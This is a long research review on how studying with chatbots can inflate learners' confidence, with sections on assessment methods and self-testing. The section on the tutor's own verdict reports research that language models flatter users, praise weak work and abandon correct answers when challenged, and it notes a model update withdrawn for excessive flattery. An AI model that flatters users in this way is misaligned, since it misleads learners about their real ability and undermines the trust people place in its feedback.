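Much of the error may have come from overestimating ChatGPT. Participants thought it would have solved 17.7 of the problems on its own, but when Fernandes and colleagues ran it 100 times, it averaged 13.7. Someone who mostly accepts ChatGPT's answers and thinks nearly all of them are right will naturally overestimate their joint score, even if they don't think they have become better at logic.

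Participants' opinion of their own ability hardly changed. Before starting, they thought they would solve 11.6 problems without AI, and afterwards they thought they would have solved the same number. In an earlier study, 3,543 other people averaged 9.5 on the same problems without help, so the participants may have slightly overestimated themselves. But they gave no sign of believing that ChatGPT had taught them anything.

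The published version of the research adds a second experiment. According to *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, from HIIT, a computing research institute in Helsinki, people overestimated their results even when the researchers promised extra pay for accurate self-assessments. Most sent ChatGPT only one message per problem. People who knew more about AI were more overconfident, so teaching students how LLMs work may not be enough to correct their judgment.

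*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), which discusses both law-test experiments, argues that when people use AI, what they produce no longer shows what they can do. A novice's essay can look like an expert's. The experiments don't test this directly, but the argument helps explain why their results can't be applied to learning. Even a student who could judge the quality of such an essay perfectly would not know how well they could write one alone.

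### When overconfidence appears

Overconfidence was clearest among people who judged their own work with ChatGPT, and among students who reviewed a text without having to answer anything. Using ChatGPT made little difference to those students' overconfidence. Students predicted their performance more accurately after filling in blanks, which suggests that a student should attempt some questions before deciding whether they are ready for a test.

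Having just taken a test can help students judge how much they have learned, but they can still be wrong. The Middlebury undergraduates underestimated themselves after their test, while the GPT Base students in Turkey did not seem to notice that they had done worse than their classmates.

None of these studies settles whether studying with a chatbot adds to overconfidence. Klopukh asked for predicted scores but did not let students use a chatbot. Kreijkes and colleagues tested pupils after a delay but did not ask for predictions. A decisive study would combine these strengths:

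1. Randomly assign students to a general-purpose chatbot, a purpose-built tutor, or good study materials without AI, and give them all the same amount of time.
2. Before any test, ask them to predict their percentage score on each topic, both that day and a month later, making clear that they will have no help.
3. Test them on both dates, and include some problems that differ from those they practised.
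4. For each group, calculate the average calibration gap and how well students ranked their topics.

Some students in each group should make no predictions, because predicting a score might change how students study. Klopukh also suggests that students' early predictions may have influenced their later ones.

Such a study would need far more students than the Tehran course had. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, a common rule is

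students per group = 16 × (SD of the calibration gaps ÷ difference to detect)²

In the Maryland experiment, the gaps between students' predicted and actual scores on a single passage had a standard deviation of about 24 points. To detect a 6-point difference in overconfidence, researchers would need 16 × (24 ÷ 6)², or 256 students per group. They would need fewer if each student made predictions about several topics, because averaging each student's gaps would reduce the random variation.

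Letting students choose what to revise before the later test would also help. An overconfident student who revises anyway may lose nothing, but one who stops too early or revises the wrong topic will lose marks.

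## Why can studying with a chatbot feel like more learning than it is?

Students can't inspect their own memory, so they judge what they know from signs such as how easily an explanation reads, how hard they are working, or whether someone has told them they are right. Psychologists call these signs cues, and had studied most of them long before ChatGPT. A chatbot can produce several misleading cues in a single session, so a student could leave it overconfident for at least six reasons. The evidence for the older explanations is good, but it comes mostly from studies of word lists, short passages, lectures and search engines. Few experiments have tested them on students using a chatbot, and in some of these, chatbot users reported learning less than other participants did.

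### An answer on the screen makes remembering look easy

Students usually study with both the question and the answer in front of them, but on a test they see only the question. *Illusions of Competence in Monitoring One's Knowledge During Study* (Koriat and Bjork, 2005) showed how this can mislead people. In one experiment, 20 students saw pairs of words for five seconds each. After each pair, they estimated their chance of recalling the second word when shown only the first. They took the test about a minute after the last pair.

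Some pairs followed the order in which people naturally connect the words. For example, "kittens" makes about 72 percent of people think of "cats". Other pairs reversed that order, such as "cats" followed by "kittens", where the first word makes only 2 percent of people think of the second.

| Word pairs | Predicted recall | Actual recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural order | 78% | 79% |
| Reverse order | 76% | 60% |
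| Unrelated words | 37% | 24% |

The students' predictions for the natural order were almost perfect, so seeing the answer doesn't by itself cause overconfidence. They were overconfident when the answer made a connection look obvious, even though the question alone would rarely bring it to mind.

People also seem to ignore forgetting when they judge this way. Koriat and Bjork describe another experiment in which people made the same predictions whether they expected the test immediately or a week later. Those expecting it after a week predicted they would recall over half of the words, but they recalled less than a fifth.

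A chatbot's worked solution may be like a pair of words in reverse order. Each line seems to follow from the one before, but on the test the student has to produce it. If so, students should be most overconfident about steps that are easy to follow but hard to come up with. They should also judge their learning more accurately if they wait and then look only at the question. In a later paper, *Illusions of competence during study can be remedied by manipulations*, the same two psychologists found that the bias shrank when people judged after a delay or had already taken a test of this kind.

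None of the chatbot experiments described so far varied whether the answer was on the screen when students predicted their scores. Klopukh's Maryland experiment came closest. In it, re-reading a passage raised students' confidence about as much as a plain ChatGPT outline did, so a chatbot would be only one of many ways to create this illusion.

### Recalling feels worse than rereading but lasts longer

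Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, had 180 undergraduates learn a short passage about the sun or sea otters in four periods. One group read it in all four. A second group read it in the first period and wrote down whatever they could remember in the other three, without feedback. A third group read it in three periods and recalled it in one. Before leaving, everyone rated from 1 to 7 how well they expected to remember the passage in a week. Half the students took a final test after five minutes and the other half after a week.

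| How students spent the four periods | Predicted memory (1–7) | Recall after 5 minutes | Recall after a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading in all four | 4.8 | 83% | 40% |
| Reading in three, recalling in one | 4.2 | 78% | 56% |
| Reading in one, recalling in three | 4.0 | 71% | 61% |

The most confident group remembered the least after a week, even though they had gone through the passage about 14 times, compared with about three times for the students in the last row. Their confidence would have been justified if the test had come after five minutes, but they wrongly assumed that what was fresh in their minds would stay there.

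Asking a chatbot to explain something again is a lot like rereading. This result suggests that a student who spends an evening this way will feel well prepared and may do well on a test that night, but will later fall behind someone who kept trying to recall the material. Akgun and Toker's seven-week study supports the prediction about learning, because students who had to answer a chatbot's adaptive questions from memory scored higher than those who asked it whatever they liked. It doesn't show whether the second group felt better prepared. To test both confidence and learning, researchers would need to ask students at the end of each kind of session how well they expect to do on a test, then give the test weeks later.

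### Hard work can feel like failing

Physics students at Harvard learned more when they had to work problems out, but felt they had learned less. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised crossover experiment with 149 students. Two of the researchers, Kelly Miller and Greg Kestin, later tested the PS2 Pal physics tutor. Each student took a class on static equilibrium and another on fluids, one as a polished lecture and the other as an active class. In the lecture, the instructor solved the example problems while students filled in the answers. In the active class, small groups tried each problem before the instructor gave the same solution. Both classes used the same slides and handouts.

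At the end of each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class", then took a 12-question test. They scored 0.46 SD higher after the active class than after the lecture, but rated their learning 0.56 SD lower. Deslauriers and colleagues argue that students took the extra effort as a sign that they were learning badly. The lecturers had also tried to be as fluent as possible, which may have raised the ratings for lectures.

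Other studies have had mixed results. In line with the Harvard finding, *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* found that 67.5 percent of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77 percent in classes with little. But in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised crossover trial, students felt they had learned more in the active sessions. They already had degrees and had completed a year of medical school, and may have been better at judging their own learning.

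If students read effort as failure, they should underrate a tutor that makes them think and overrate a chatbot that does the work. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement*, found something similar among 30 participants who took notes on lecture videos. Each participant tried three versions of an AI tool, which supplied finished notes, short summaries to build notes from, or just a transcript. On a closed-book test, they did worst with the finished notes and best with the summaries. Yet they liked the finished notes most, because they were easy to use. They may have preferred the convenience without believing they learned more. The summaries also offered a moderate amount of help, so the hardest way to study isn't necessarily the best.

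*Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) tested this more directly and found the opposite. In an experiment with about 400 people, those whose LLM tutor used questions to lead them towards an answer (Socratic questioning) rated their learning 0.52 SD higher, and the feedback 0.34 SD more effective, than those who only got explanations. One possible reason is that a tutor's questions lead to a right answer, so the effort may feel like progress in a way that writing down half of a forgotten passage does not. Only test scores could show whether the higher ratings were justified.

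Kobler and colleagues argue that instant answers and smooth conversation can lead students to rate a tutor highly even though they learn less from it. This could be a serious problem if a company relies mainly on ratings to improve its tutor. But the experiment with guiding questions suggests that high ratings and good teaching don't always conflict.

### Knowledge within reach can feel like one's own

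People sometimes treat information they can look up as something they already know. In nine experiments published in 2015, Fisher, Goddu and Keil asked people questions such as how a zipper works. Half searched for the answers online, and the others received the same answers directly. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics without help. The people who had searched rated themselves higher, although they had learned nothing more. This happened even when the search turned up nothing useful.

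Later evidence is mixed but mostly supports the finding. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) replicated it in four experiments. *Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments* (Bittner and Storm, 2021) found no conclusive evidence that searching affected how people judged their own knowledge.

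A related illusion occurs without the internet. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. Their ratings fell after they wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these things worked. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms like these more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Many people know what a zipper does and what its parts look like, but don't notice that they can't explain how the parts work together until they try.

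A chatbot could strengthen both illusions because it can explain almost anything in seconds. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that easier access to outside information, including through questions put to an AI, will leave more people believing that they understand things deeply. This reasonably extends the older findings, but the paper doesn't test it with an experiment. The closest evidence from chatbots doesn't support it. In Fernandes and colleagues' experiment, using ChatGPT on law-test problems didn't change participants' estimates of how many they could solve alone. But those were logic problems, and solving them is different from explaining how things work. A fairer test would repeat Fisher's experiment with a chatbot, giving half the participants printed copies of its answers.

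Some of the evidence that the weakest students are the most overconfident may not show that they are worse at judging themselves. Kobler and colleagues cite an experiment by Kruger and Dunning (1999), in which students in the bottom quarter thought they were at the 62nd percentile, about 50 points too high. But if every student guessed the 62nd percentile, the bottom quarter would still be about 50 points too high on average, and the top quarter would look too modest, even if weak students judged themselves no worse than others did.

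The same problem affects *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025), which sorted people by how much they knew after watching explainer videos and found that those who knew least overrated their understanding most. Viewers also seemed to judge their understanding more accurately after demanding follow-up tasks. This finding is more useful to a student reviewing a chatbot's explanation.

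### The chatbot takes over checking and planning

A student working alone has to decide what to do next, check whether it worked and notice mistakes. Psychologists call this metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. It takes effort, but it shows students what they don't know. If a chatbot plans the work and fixes the errors, students may never discover those gaps.

Fan and colleagues (2024) called this "metacognitive laziness". They randomly assigned 117 university students to do a writing task with ChatGPT, a human expert, writing-analysis tools or no extra help. The ChatGPT group improved their essays the most but didn't gain significantly more knowledge than the other groups or apply it significantly better. The groups also differed in how often and in what order they planned and checked their work. These differences fit metacognitive laziness, but the experiment did not show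 that ChatGPT users learned less.

This idea predicts that people who encounter fewer mistakes will be more overconfident. The programmers who learned the Trio library with AI ran into fewer errors than the others but rated their learning lower, so they noticed that something was missing despite having less practice at fixing errors. In contrast, *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement but scored lower than classmates who used traditional methods. Hidden mistakes could also have helped keep pupils in the Chinese county from noticing their losses.

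People also misjudge when a chatbot will save them time. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 2,691 people doing simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. People expected AI to save about 56 seconds per task, but it saved about 8. On the easiest tasks, it made them 10 seconds slower. People didn't correct this mistake with experience. Those required to use AI for their first two tasks chose it for 44.5 percent of later tasks, compared with 27.7 percent for those who had started alone. The experiment measured time, not learning, but a student who uses a chatbot out of habit will have fewer chances to find out what they can do alone.

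### The tutor's own verdict may be too kind

Students also judge their progress by what a teacher tells them. A chatbot that praises weak work or agrees with a wrong answer could make even a careful student overconfident. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) found that chatbots gave more favourable feedback on a text if the user said they liked it, and often abandoned correct answers when questioned. This happens partly because companies train chatbots on people's ratings of replies, and people sometimes prefer agreement to a correct answer. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering. These findings concern older models and mostly not tutoring, so they are better evidence of a risk than of how often today's students get false praise.

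Even a model that doesn't flatter students may overestimate what a beginner can do. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) tested this with 630 steps from chemistry problems that ten students had solved while thinking aloud. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to estimate the chance that the student would get the next step right. One version of the test gave the model only what the student had just said, while the other added the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutoring program's feedback.

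| What GPT-4.1 saw | Average predicted success | Actual success | Overestimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The student's last words | 69% | 36% | 33 points |
| The last words and the wider context | 83% | 36% | 47 points |

The extra information made the estimates worse. GPT-4.1 could also hardly tell which steps a student would get right. Between a step that a student got right and one that a student got wrong, it gave the correct one a higher chance of success only 53 to 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When it had to answer yes or no, it overestimated less and was right about 53 or 54 percent of the time, but predicting failure at every step would have been right 64 percent of the time.

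Borchers and colleagues compare this to the "expert blind spot", in which people who know a subject well forget how hard it is for beginners. They suggest that models learn from polished solutions, which leave out hesitation and confusion. GPT-4.1 was supposed to continue as a beginner would, but after one student said only "Two atoms", it produced a nearly complete solution.

A tutor that made the same mistake might stop giving hints too soon or tell students they were ready for harder problems. But GPT-4.1 was making predictions rather than teaching, and the students never saw those predictions. The researchers also gave it very simple instructions and used only ten students and one subject. Strict instructions may also make a tutor too demanding, as LearnLM sometimes was with British pupils, even if the underlying model tends to be optimistic. To test how favorable feedback affects students,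 researchers could randomly vary the tutor's praise while keeping its explanations the same, then compare predicted scores with actual ones.

### One evening with a chatbot

Suppose Nadia is studying chemistry and wants to know which ingredient will run out first in a reaction. Two units of hydrogen combine with one unit of oxygen to make water, and she has three units of hydrogen and two of oxygen. Hydrogen will run out first, even though she has more of it. She can work this out by dividing each amount by the number of units the reaction needs, which gives 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 for hydrogen and 2 ÷ 1 = 2 for oxygen. The ingredient with the smaller result runs out first.

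| What happens | What Nadia concludes | What she has overlooked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chatbot shows the solution, and every line makes sense. | "I would have thought of that." | With the solution hidden, she might not think of dividing. |
| She asks for the explanation again, and it is even clearer. | "It's sinking in." | She hasn't tried to recall it. |
| She tries a new problem, struggles for four minutes and asks for the answer. | "Trying it myself was a waste of time." | The struggle may have been the most useful part. |
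| She asks why the method works and gets a good reply. | "I understand the reason." | She can find the reason, but hasn't tried to explain it. |
| The chatbot corrects a slip and chooses the next problem. | "That went smoothly." | She didn't find the slip or decide what to practise. |
| She gives a half-right answer, and the chatbot replies that she has got it. | "I'm ready." | The chatbot may expect more of her than she can do. |

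A week later, a test asks Nadia which ingredient will run out first in making ammonia. The reaction needs one unit of nitrogen for every three of hydrogen, and she has two units of nitrogen and five of hydrogen. If she has forgotten to divide, she will pick nitrogen because two is less than five. The right answer is hydrogen, since 5 ÷ 3 is about 1.7, which is less than 2.

All the cues in this example push Nadia towards overconfidence, but a real session might contain only one or two of them. She could also notice that the chatbot did most of the work.

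### When chatbot users felt they had learned less

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that fluent answers don't always make people feel they have learned more. Across seven experiments with 10,462 participants, people who learned about a topic from LLM summaries reported shallower knowledge than those who used ordinary web search.

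*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the main experiments. In one, 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT to find out how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for a friend. According to ScienceAlert, they could use the tool for as long as they liked. In another, 1,979 people got the same information either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. A third compared Google's search results with its AI Overview, so that everyone used the same company's product.

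People who used the summaries spent less time learning and said they had learned fewer new things. They also wrote shorter and less original advice, which other people were less likely to follow. They may therefore have been right to feel that they had learned less. Advice isn't a knowledge test, though, and participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice, so some may have known more than they bothered to write.

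If Fisher's finding is right, searching the web makes people overestimate what they know, so Melumad and Yun's web-search group may have been overconfident. The summary readers could then have felt less knowledgeable than the searchers and still have overestimated themselves. The results show that LLM summaries inflated confidence less than searching did, if they inflated it at all.

These results are harder to reconcile with the Harvard physics classes, where students worked harder and felt they had learned less. In these results, people also felt they had learned less, but they had worked less. Perhaps the kind of effort matters, because getting stuck on a problem feels like a lack of understanding, while opening one website after another feels like gathering knowledge. Nobody has tested this explanation by comparing the two kinds of effort in one experiment.

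Knowing that the chatbot did the work could also lower a student's confidence, as it may have done for the Trio programmers and the Tehran students who used an LLM freely. One participant in Eleftheriou and colleagues' study said of the standard chatbot that "you don't use that much brain cells". A student may find an explanation clear, which would raise confidence, but also know that the chatbot solved the problem, which would lower it.

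That would explain why the results differ, but an account in which some cues raise confidence and others lower it can explain almost any result afterwards. A stricter version would predict that chatbots raise confidence when they explain things and lower it when they do the work. The existing evidence doesn't fit that version very well. Melumad and Yun's summaries explained things, and people still felt they had learned less. In the programming experiments by Lehmann and colleagues, the LLM could do much of the work, yet people felt they had learned more than others who had made the same progress.

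A lack of recent testing may be another reason, since being tested reduced overconfidence about word pairs. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the Turkish students didn't notice their losses even just after an exam.

Average ratings may hide some illusions altogether. In another of Koriat and Bjork's word-pair experiments, students predicted that they would recall 61 percent of the words and recalled 58 percent. The averages were close even though students overestimated their recall of unrelated pairs and underestimated their recall of closely related ones.

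## How can someone taught by a chatbot prove what they can do?

The most convincing proof is a good score on a supervised test taken several weeks after the studying ended, with new problems that someone else wrote and marked. But no single test covers every skill, and some educators doubt that people who will always have AI should have to work without it. People who teach themselves also have nobody to set them a test.

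### Why test people without AI?

A graduate who writes reports or code for a living will probably have AI available, so a closed-book exam tests them in conditions they may rarely meet again. University Affairs' *Reconsidering the value of exams in the age of AI* makes this argument and adds that exams can mismeasure even unaided knowledge. Students may memorise material they can't use, or understand it but be unable to recall it under pressure or write quickly enough. The economist Joshua Gans, in *Blue books are a bad idea*, objects that students cram for exams and then forget what they learned. He would rather use AI to make testing cheap enough that students could retake a test until they knew the material.

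A good reply to the argument about working conditions is that people need some knowledge to check what AI gives them. Many of the Turkish students copied GPT-4's wrong answers, and the adults who solved law-test problems with ChatGPT greatly overestimated its accuracy. This reply becomes somewhat weaker as models make fewer mistakes, but a user still has to notice when a chatbot has correctly answered the wrong question.

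Later learning also builds on earlier learning. A student who let a chatbot do the algebra will find calculus hard to follow, even if the chatbot explains it well.

Some work also leaves no chance to consult AI. A nurse has to notice that a patient is getting worse, and a teacher has to answer the question a pupil has just asked. People who use AI for a project may still have to defend the work in a meeting. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes business students at New York University who handed in thoughtful project analyses, but many could not explain a single decision in their own work when questioned in class.

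These replies justify testing some skills without AI, but not all. Ansari (2026), in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, reviewed 55 policy documents, mostly from universities, and found only four that prohibited AI by default. Ansari supports testing unaided ability in one part of a degree and allowing AI in the rest. This seems sensible, but such designs are largely untested. Only five of the 27 research sources on assessment design that Ansari reviewed were empirical studies.

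A written exam can test whether students remember facts and can solve short problems, including unfamiliar ones. It is a poor test of whether they can run a laboratory experiment, hold a conversation in Spanish, improve a long report over several weeks or use AI well. Igor Chirikov, who studies higher education at UC Berkeley, told Maya Kapoor that proctored oral exams and handwritten in-class exams test only a narrow set of skills.

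### What grades for unsupervised work can hide

Chirikov's own research helps explain why many universities are returning to supervised exams anyway. *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (2026) analysed more than 500,000 grades given in 319 courses at a large Texas university between 2018 and 2025. Chirikov used syllabuses from August 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, to measure what share of each course's tasks involved writing or coding, which AI does well. He then compared how grades changed in courses with higher and lower shares.

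After ChatGPT's release, the proportion of A grades rose by 13 percentage points more in courses made up entirely of writing and coding than in courses with none. Writing and coding made up well under half of the tasks in most courses, and 24 percent on average. For a course with that average share, the estimate implies an extra rise of about 3 points (0.24 × 13).

To test whether students earned more A grades because AI had taught them more, Chirikov divided the courses by how much homework counted towards the final grade. Where it counted for 30 percent or less, he found no clear effect of AI. Where it counted for more, the effect was 16 points larger, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 4 to 29. Chirikov argues that real learning would have raised grades in both kinds of course, so AI was probably doing some of the homework.

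This is good evidence of grade inflation but only indirect evidence about learning. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* states that proctored exams showed no comparable gains in Chirikov's research, but he had no separate exam scores, only final grades that combine homework with exams. Students in homework-heavy courses might also have learned more from AI because they had more homework to practise on. Separate scores for homework and exams would help settle whether they did.

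In March 2026 the economist Roberto Serrano gave 86 students at Brown University a closed-book exam to take at home, because many were still traumatised by a shooting on campus. The average was 96 out of 100, although he had made the exam harder than in earlier years, when averages were between 65 and 80. *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that dozens of students gave the same convoluted proof that ChatGPT produced. After Serrano announced that the final would be in person, 27 students dropped the course, including 22 with perfect scores, and the 59 who took the final averaged 48.

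The two exams had different questions, and trauma may have affected scores on the final. Still, the fall from 96 to 48 suggests that the take-home scores showed almost nothing about what students could do alone.

Changing the exam format can itself lower scores. *Assessment Validity in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) reports that in a Norwegian course in organisation and leadership, between 3 and 6 percent of students failed each year from 2021 to 2024, when the exam was take-home. In 2025 the university switched to a supervised closed-book exam, and 18.4 percent failed. The share of A grades hardly changed. The researchers suspect that AI had been helping weaker students pass. But failures were also rare in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so losing access to books and having less time probably explain part of the increase.

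### Other ways to check

| Method | What it shows best | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proctored written exam | Knowledge and problem-solving across a whole course | Covers few practical skills and can penalise slow writers |
| Oral questioning | Whether students can explain and defend their work | Takes a lot of time, and examiners differ in strictness |
| Short handwritten recall | Whether students remember what they submitted | Students can memorise an outline they don't understand |
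| Supervised practical work | Whether students can do the task itself | Needs space, equipment and someone to watch |
| Delayed test on new problems | Durable mastery | Hard to arrange once a course has ended |

Even a proctored exam may not be secure. University Affairs quotes researchers who warn that some smart glasses can show AI answers on the inside of the lens, where a proctor can't see them.

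Oral exams let an examiner follow up on a vague answer, but they take a long time. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) cites an instructor who spent twenty hours examining forty students. It also cites British medical exams in which examiners' strictness alone changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25. Students working in a second language may know the material but struggle to explain it under pressure.

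AI can reduce the cost of oral exams. Ipeirotis and Rizakos had a voice chatbot examine 73 NYU students over two semesters, asking about each student's project and a case from the course. Three AI models marked the transcripts. Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate that a 30-minute exam would cost about $3.40 at the standard rate for voice calls. In the first semester, 70 percent of the students who answered a survey agreed that the exam tested their actual understanding, but 83 percent found it more stressful than a written exam. After several improvements, that share fell to 63 percent the next semester. The accuracy of the marks is less clear. The instructor and a teaching assistant also graded all 36 exams from the first semester, and the instructor's grades were close to those of the most lenient AI model. After reading the evidence the stricter models had cited, the instructor accepted most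 of their lower scores. Ipeirotis and Rizakos call this comparison informal and leave to future work a controlled test with experts who don't know the AI's marks.

*Explain Your Code* (2026) offers some evidence that oral scores reflect students' ability. An AI system questioned 247 students about code they had submitted. Their oral scores were unrelated to the quality of the code but correlated with their performance in the rest of their degree. Perhaps the code showed little about the students' own ability, although successful students may also be better at explaining themselves.

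An exam can also combine oral questions with practical work. *The Conversational Exam* (Barba and Stegner, 2026) describes exams, held over two days, in which 58 engineering students wrote code live in small groups while explaining their reasoning. Students could look things up and use AI under supervision, so this format can test how well someone works with AI as well as what they understand.

A delayed test is harder to organise because students have left the course by then. One solution would be to start each course with a short test of what students should remember from the previous one, using new problems.

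### Random checks in Vietnam

Tran (2026), in *AI-Assisted Learning and the Illusion of Competence*, tested "random knowledge verification", a cheap combination of oral questions and handwritten recall. The study covers 1,498 students, nearly all of whom used AI, in 38 classes at a Vietnamese public university. Students prepared reports and slides outside class. During the presentations, Tran chose students at random and asked them questions such as why they had put their argument in that order. In a separate ten-minute task, students wrote down the structure and main ideas of their assignment by hand, without devices.

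| What Tran marked | Average out of 10 |
| --- | --- |
| Submitted coursework | 7.62 |
| Oral answers | 5.88 |
| Handwritten recall | 5.21 |

The oral and handwritten scores together averaged 5.55, about 2 points below the coursework. Students who paid for AI handed in better work than those who used free tools (7.82 compared with 7.49) but did no better when questioned (5.62 compared with 5.71).

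The 2-point gap doesn't measure how much learning AI prevented. People usually can't reproduce everything in a report they wrote themselves, and Tran had no comparison group that worked without AI. The marks also measured different things, so a 7 for a well-organised report isn't the same as a 7 for remembering it. Tran taught the students and marked all the work, knowing what the study was about.

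Tran's numbers are also inconsistent. Tran writes that about ten students in a typical class answered oral questions, which would be about 380 in total, but reports oral scores for all 1,498. Each of the three groups of AI users had an average knowledge score of at least 5.61, but the average for all students was 5.55. This is impossible if the groups include every student, as their sizes suggest.

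The method may still be useful to teachers, since checking a whole class takes only ten minutes. The check would be better evidence of understanding if students also had to apply an idea from their report to a new case. Otherwise, a student who expected the check could memorise the outline of a report that a chatbot had written.

### People who never sit an exam

Many people use chatbots to learn without enrolling in a course. None of the trials described so far followed such people for months and then gave them a conventional exam, so little is known about how well they would do. The programmers who did worse on a quiz after learning Trio with AI are among the closest examples, because they were adults learning a new skill outside school. But they had only one short session, and the researchers chose the tasks.

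People who teach themselves might do better because they usually want to understand the subject and have no homework to hand in, so they have less reason to have the chatbot do the work. But they also have no teacher or exam to show them what they've missed, so they might do worse.

Someone who passes a professional exam after studying with a chatbot shows that it is possible, but individual success stories can't settle how well chatbots teach, because people who fail are less likely to write about it. A useful study would recruit people when they start learning, randomly give some a chatbot and others a good textbook, and pay for everyone to take the same public exam. It would have to count those who gave up, or it would only measure the people who felt ready.

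### How to test oneself

A self-taught learner can get fairly good evidence by borrowing an exam that somebody else designed:

1. Choose at least two past papers from an exam board, university or professional body. Put them away unread, and don't show them to the chatbot.
2. Wait at least a day after the last study session, then write down a predicted score for each topic. Predictions tend to be more accurate after a delay than straight after reading an explanation.
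3. Take one paper within the official time limit, without notes, a phone or AI.
4. Ask someone who knows the subject to mark it using the official mark scheme.
5. Take the second paper four to six weeks later. Leave some topics unrevised in between, because a test of freshly revised material says little about what lasts.

Suppose Omar has spent three months learning physics with a chatbot. Each of his test papers has 80 marks, divided equally among four topics. After the first paper, he revises only electricity, his worst topic. He takes the second paper five weeks later.

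| Topic | Predicted mark, first paper | Mark, first paper | Mark, second paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forces | 17 | 15 | 13 |
| Electricity | 17 | 6 | 14 |
| Waves | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| Energy | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| Total | 64 (80%) | 44 (55%) | 46 (57.5%) |

Omar predicted 80% on the first paper and scored 55%, a calibration gap of 25 percentage points. He was most wrong about electricity, which he had expected to be one of his best topics. Without separate predictions for each topic, he would have known that he was overconfident but not on which topics.

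His total then rose by two marks, so he might think he had forgotten nothing. But his marks on the three topics he hadn't revised fell from 38 to 32 out of 60, or from 63 to 53 percent. Before worrying about this, he should check how much his score might vary by luck. If every mark came from a separate question, a rough formula would be

typical chance difference = √(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ number of marks)

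where p is his average score as a fraction. For these topics, p is about 0.58, which gives √(2 × 0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 60), or about 9 percentage points. His 10-point fall could easily be luck. His rise in electricity, from 30 to 70 percent, is far larger than the 16 points the formula gives for 20 marks. Revision probably helped, though he may also have been unlucky with the first paper's electricity questions.

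Real exams have questions worth several marks, so luck matters more than this formula suggests. One paper may also be harder than the other, but exam boards often publish the marks needed for each grade, so Omar can compare grades instead of raw scores. A third paper would also help.

Omar can use these results to judge what he can do, but not how much the chatbot contributed to his ability. The results also won't prove much to an employer, who can't know whether he followed the rules. He would need to take a supervised exam that accepts outside candidates. For a practical skill such as programming, he could build something small from a stranger's instructions while the employer watched.

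### Why the chatbot shouldn't set and mark the test

Asking his chatbot for a quiz would be easier for Omar. This is good practice because recalling an answer helps people remember it, but a high score would be weaker evidence than the same score on a past exam paper.

The quiz may leave out topics the chatbot never explained, and Omar won't know they're missing. Chatbots can also keep choosing the same material. Ipeirotis and Rizakos told their examiner to choose randomly from eight business cases, but it chose the same one in six of the first seven exams. After they removed that case, it chose another in 14 of the next 22. They fixed this by using ordinary code to choose the case.

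Marking is another problem. In the first semester at NYU, one AI model gave the students an average of 16.3 out of 20, while another gave the same exams 13.0, so Omar's score could depend heavily on which chatbot marked his work. The models agreed much more closely after reading each other's assessments, but agreement doesn't prove that a mark is right. A chatbot that had taught Omar a wrong method might also mark it as correct, and one that tends to flatter users might be too generous.

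A conversation can also give away the answer. Suppose Omar hesitates over a circuit and the chatbot asks, "Is that because the current is the same everywhere?" He says yes and gets the mark. Challen and Zilles tried to prevent this in their typed exams with two AI agents. One talked to the student without seeing the answers or the mark scheme. The other stayed hidden, marked the replies, and gave full credit only for ideas that students offered without specific prompting. After trying the system in a class of 11, they found they still needed to do more to stop it from crediting students with the interviewer's ideas.

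If Omar can't find a person to mark his paper, he could give his finished answers and the official mark scheme to two different chatbots, each in a new conversation. He should check any question on which their marks differ. Both could still make the same mistake, but neither would have chosen the questions or helped him answer them.
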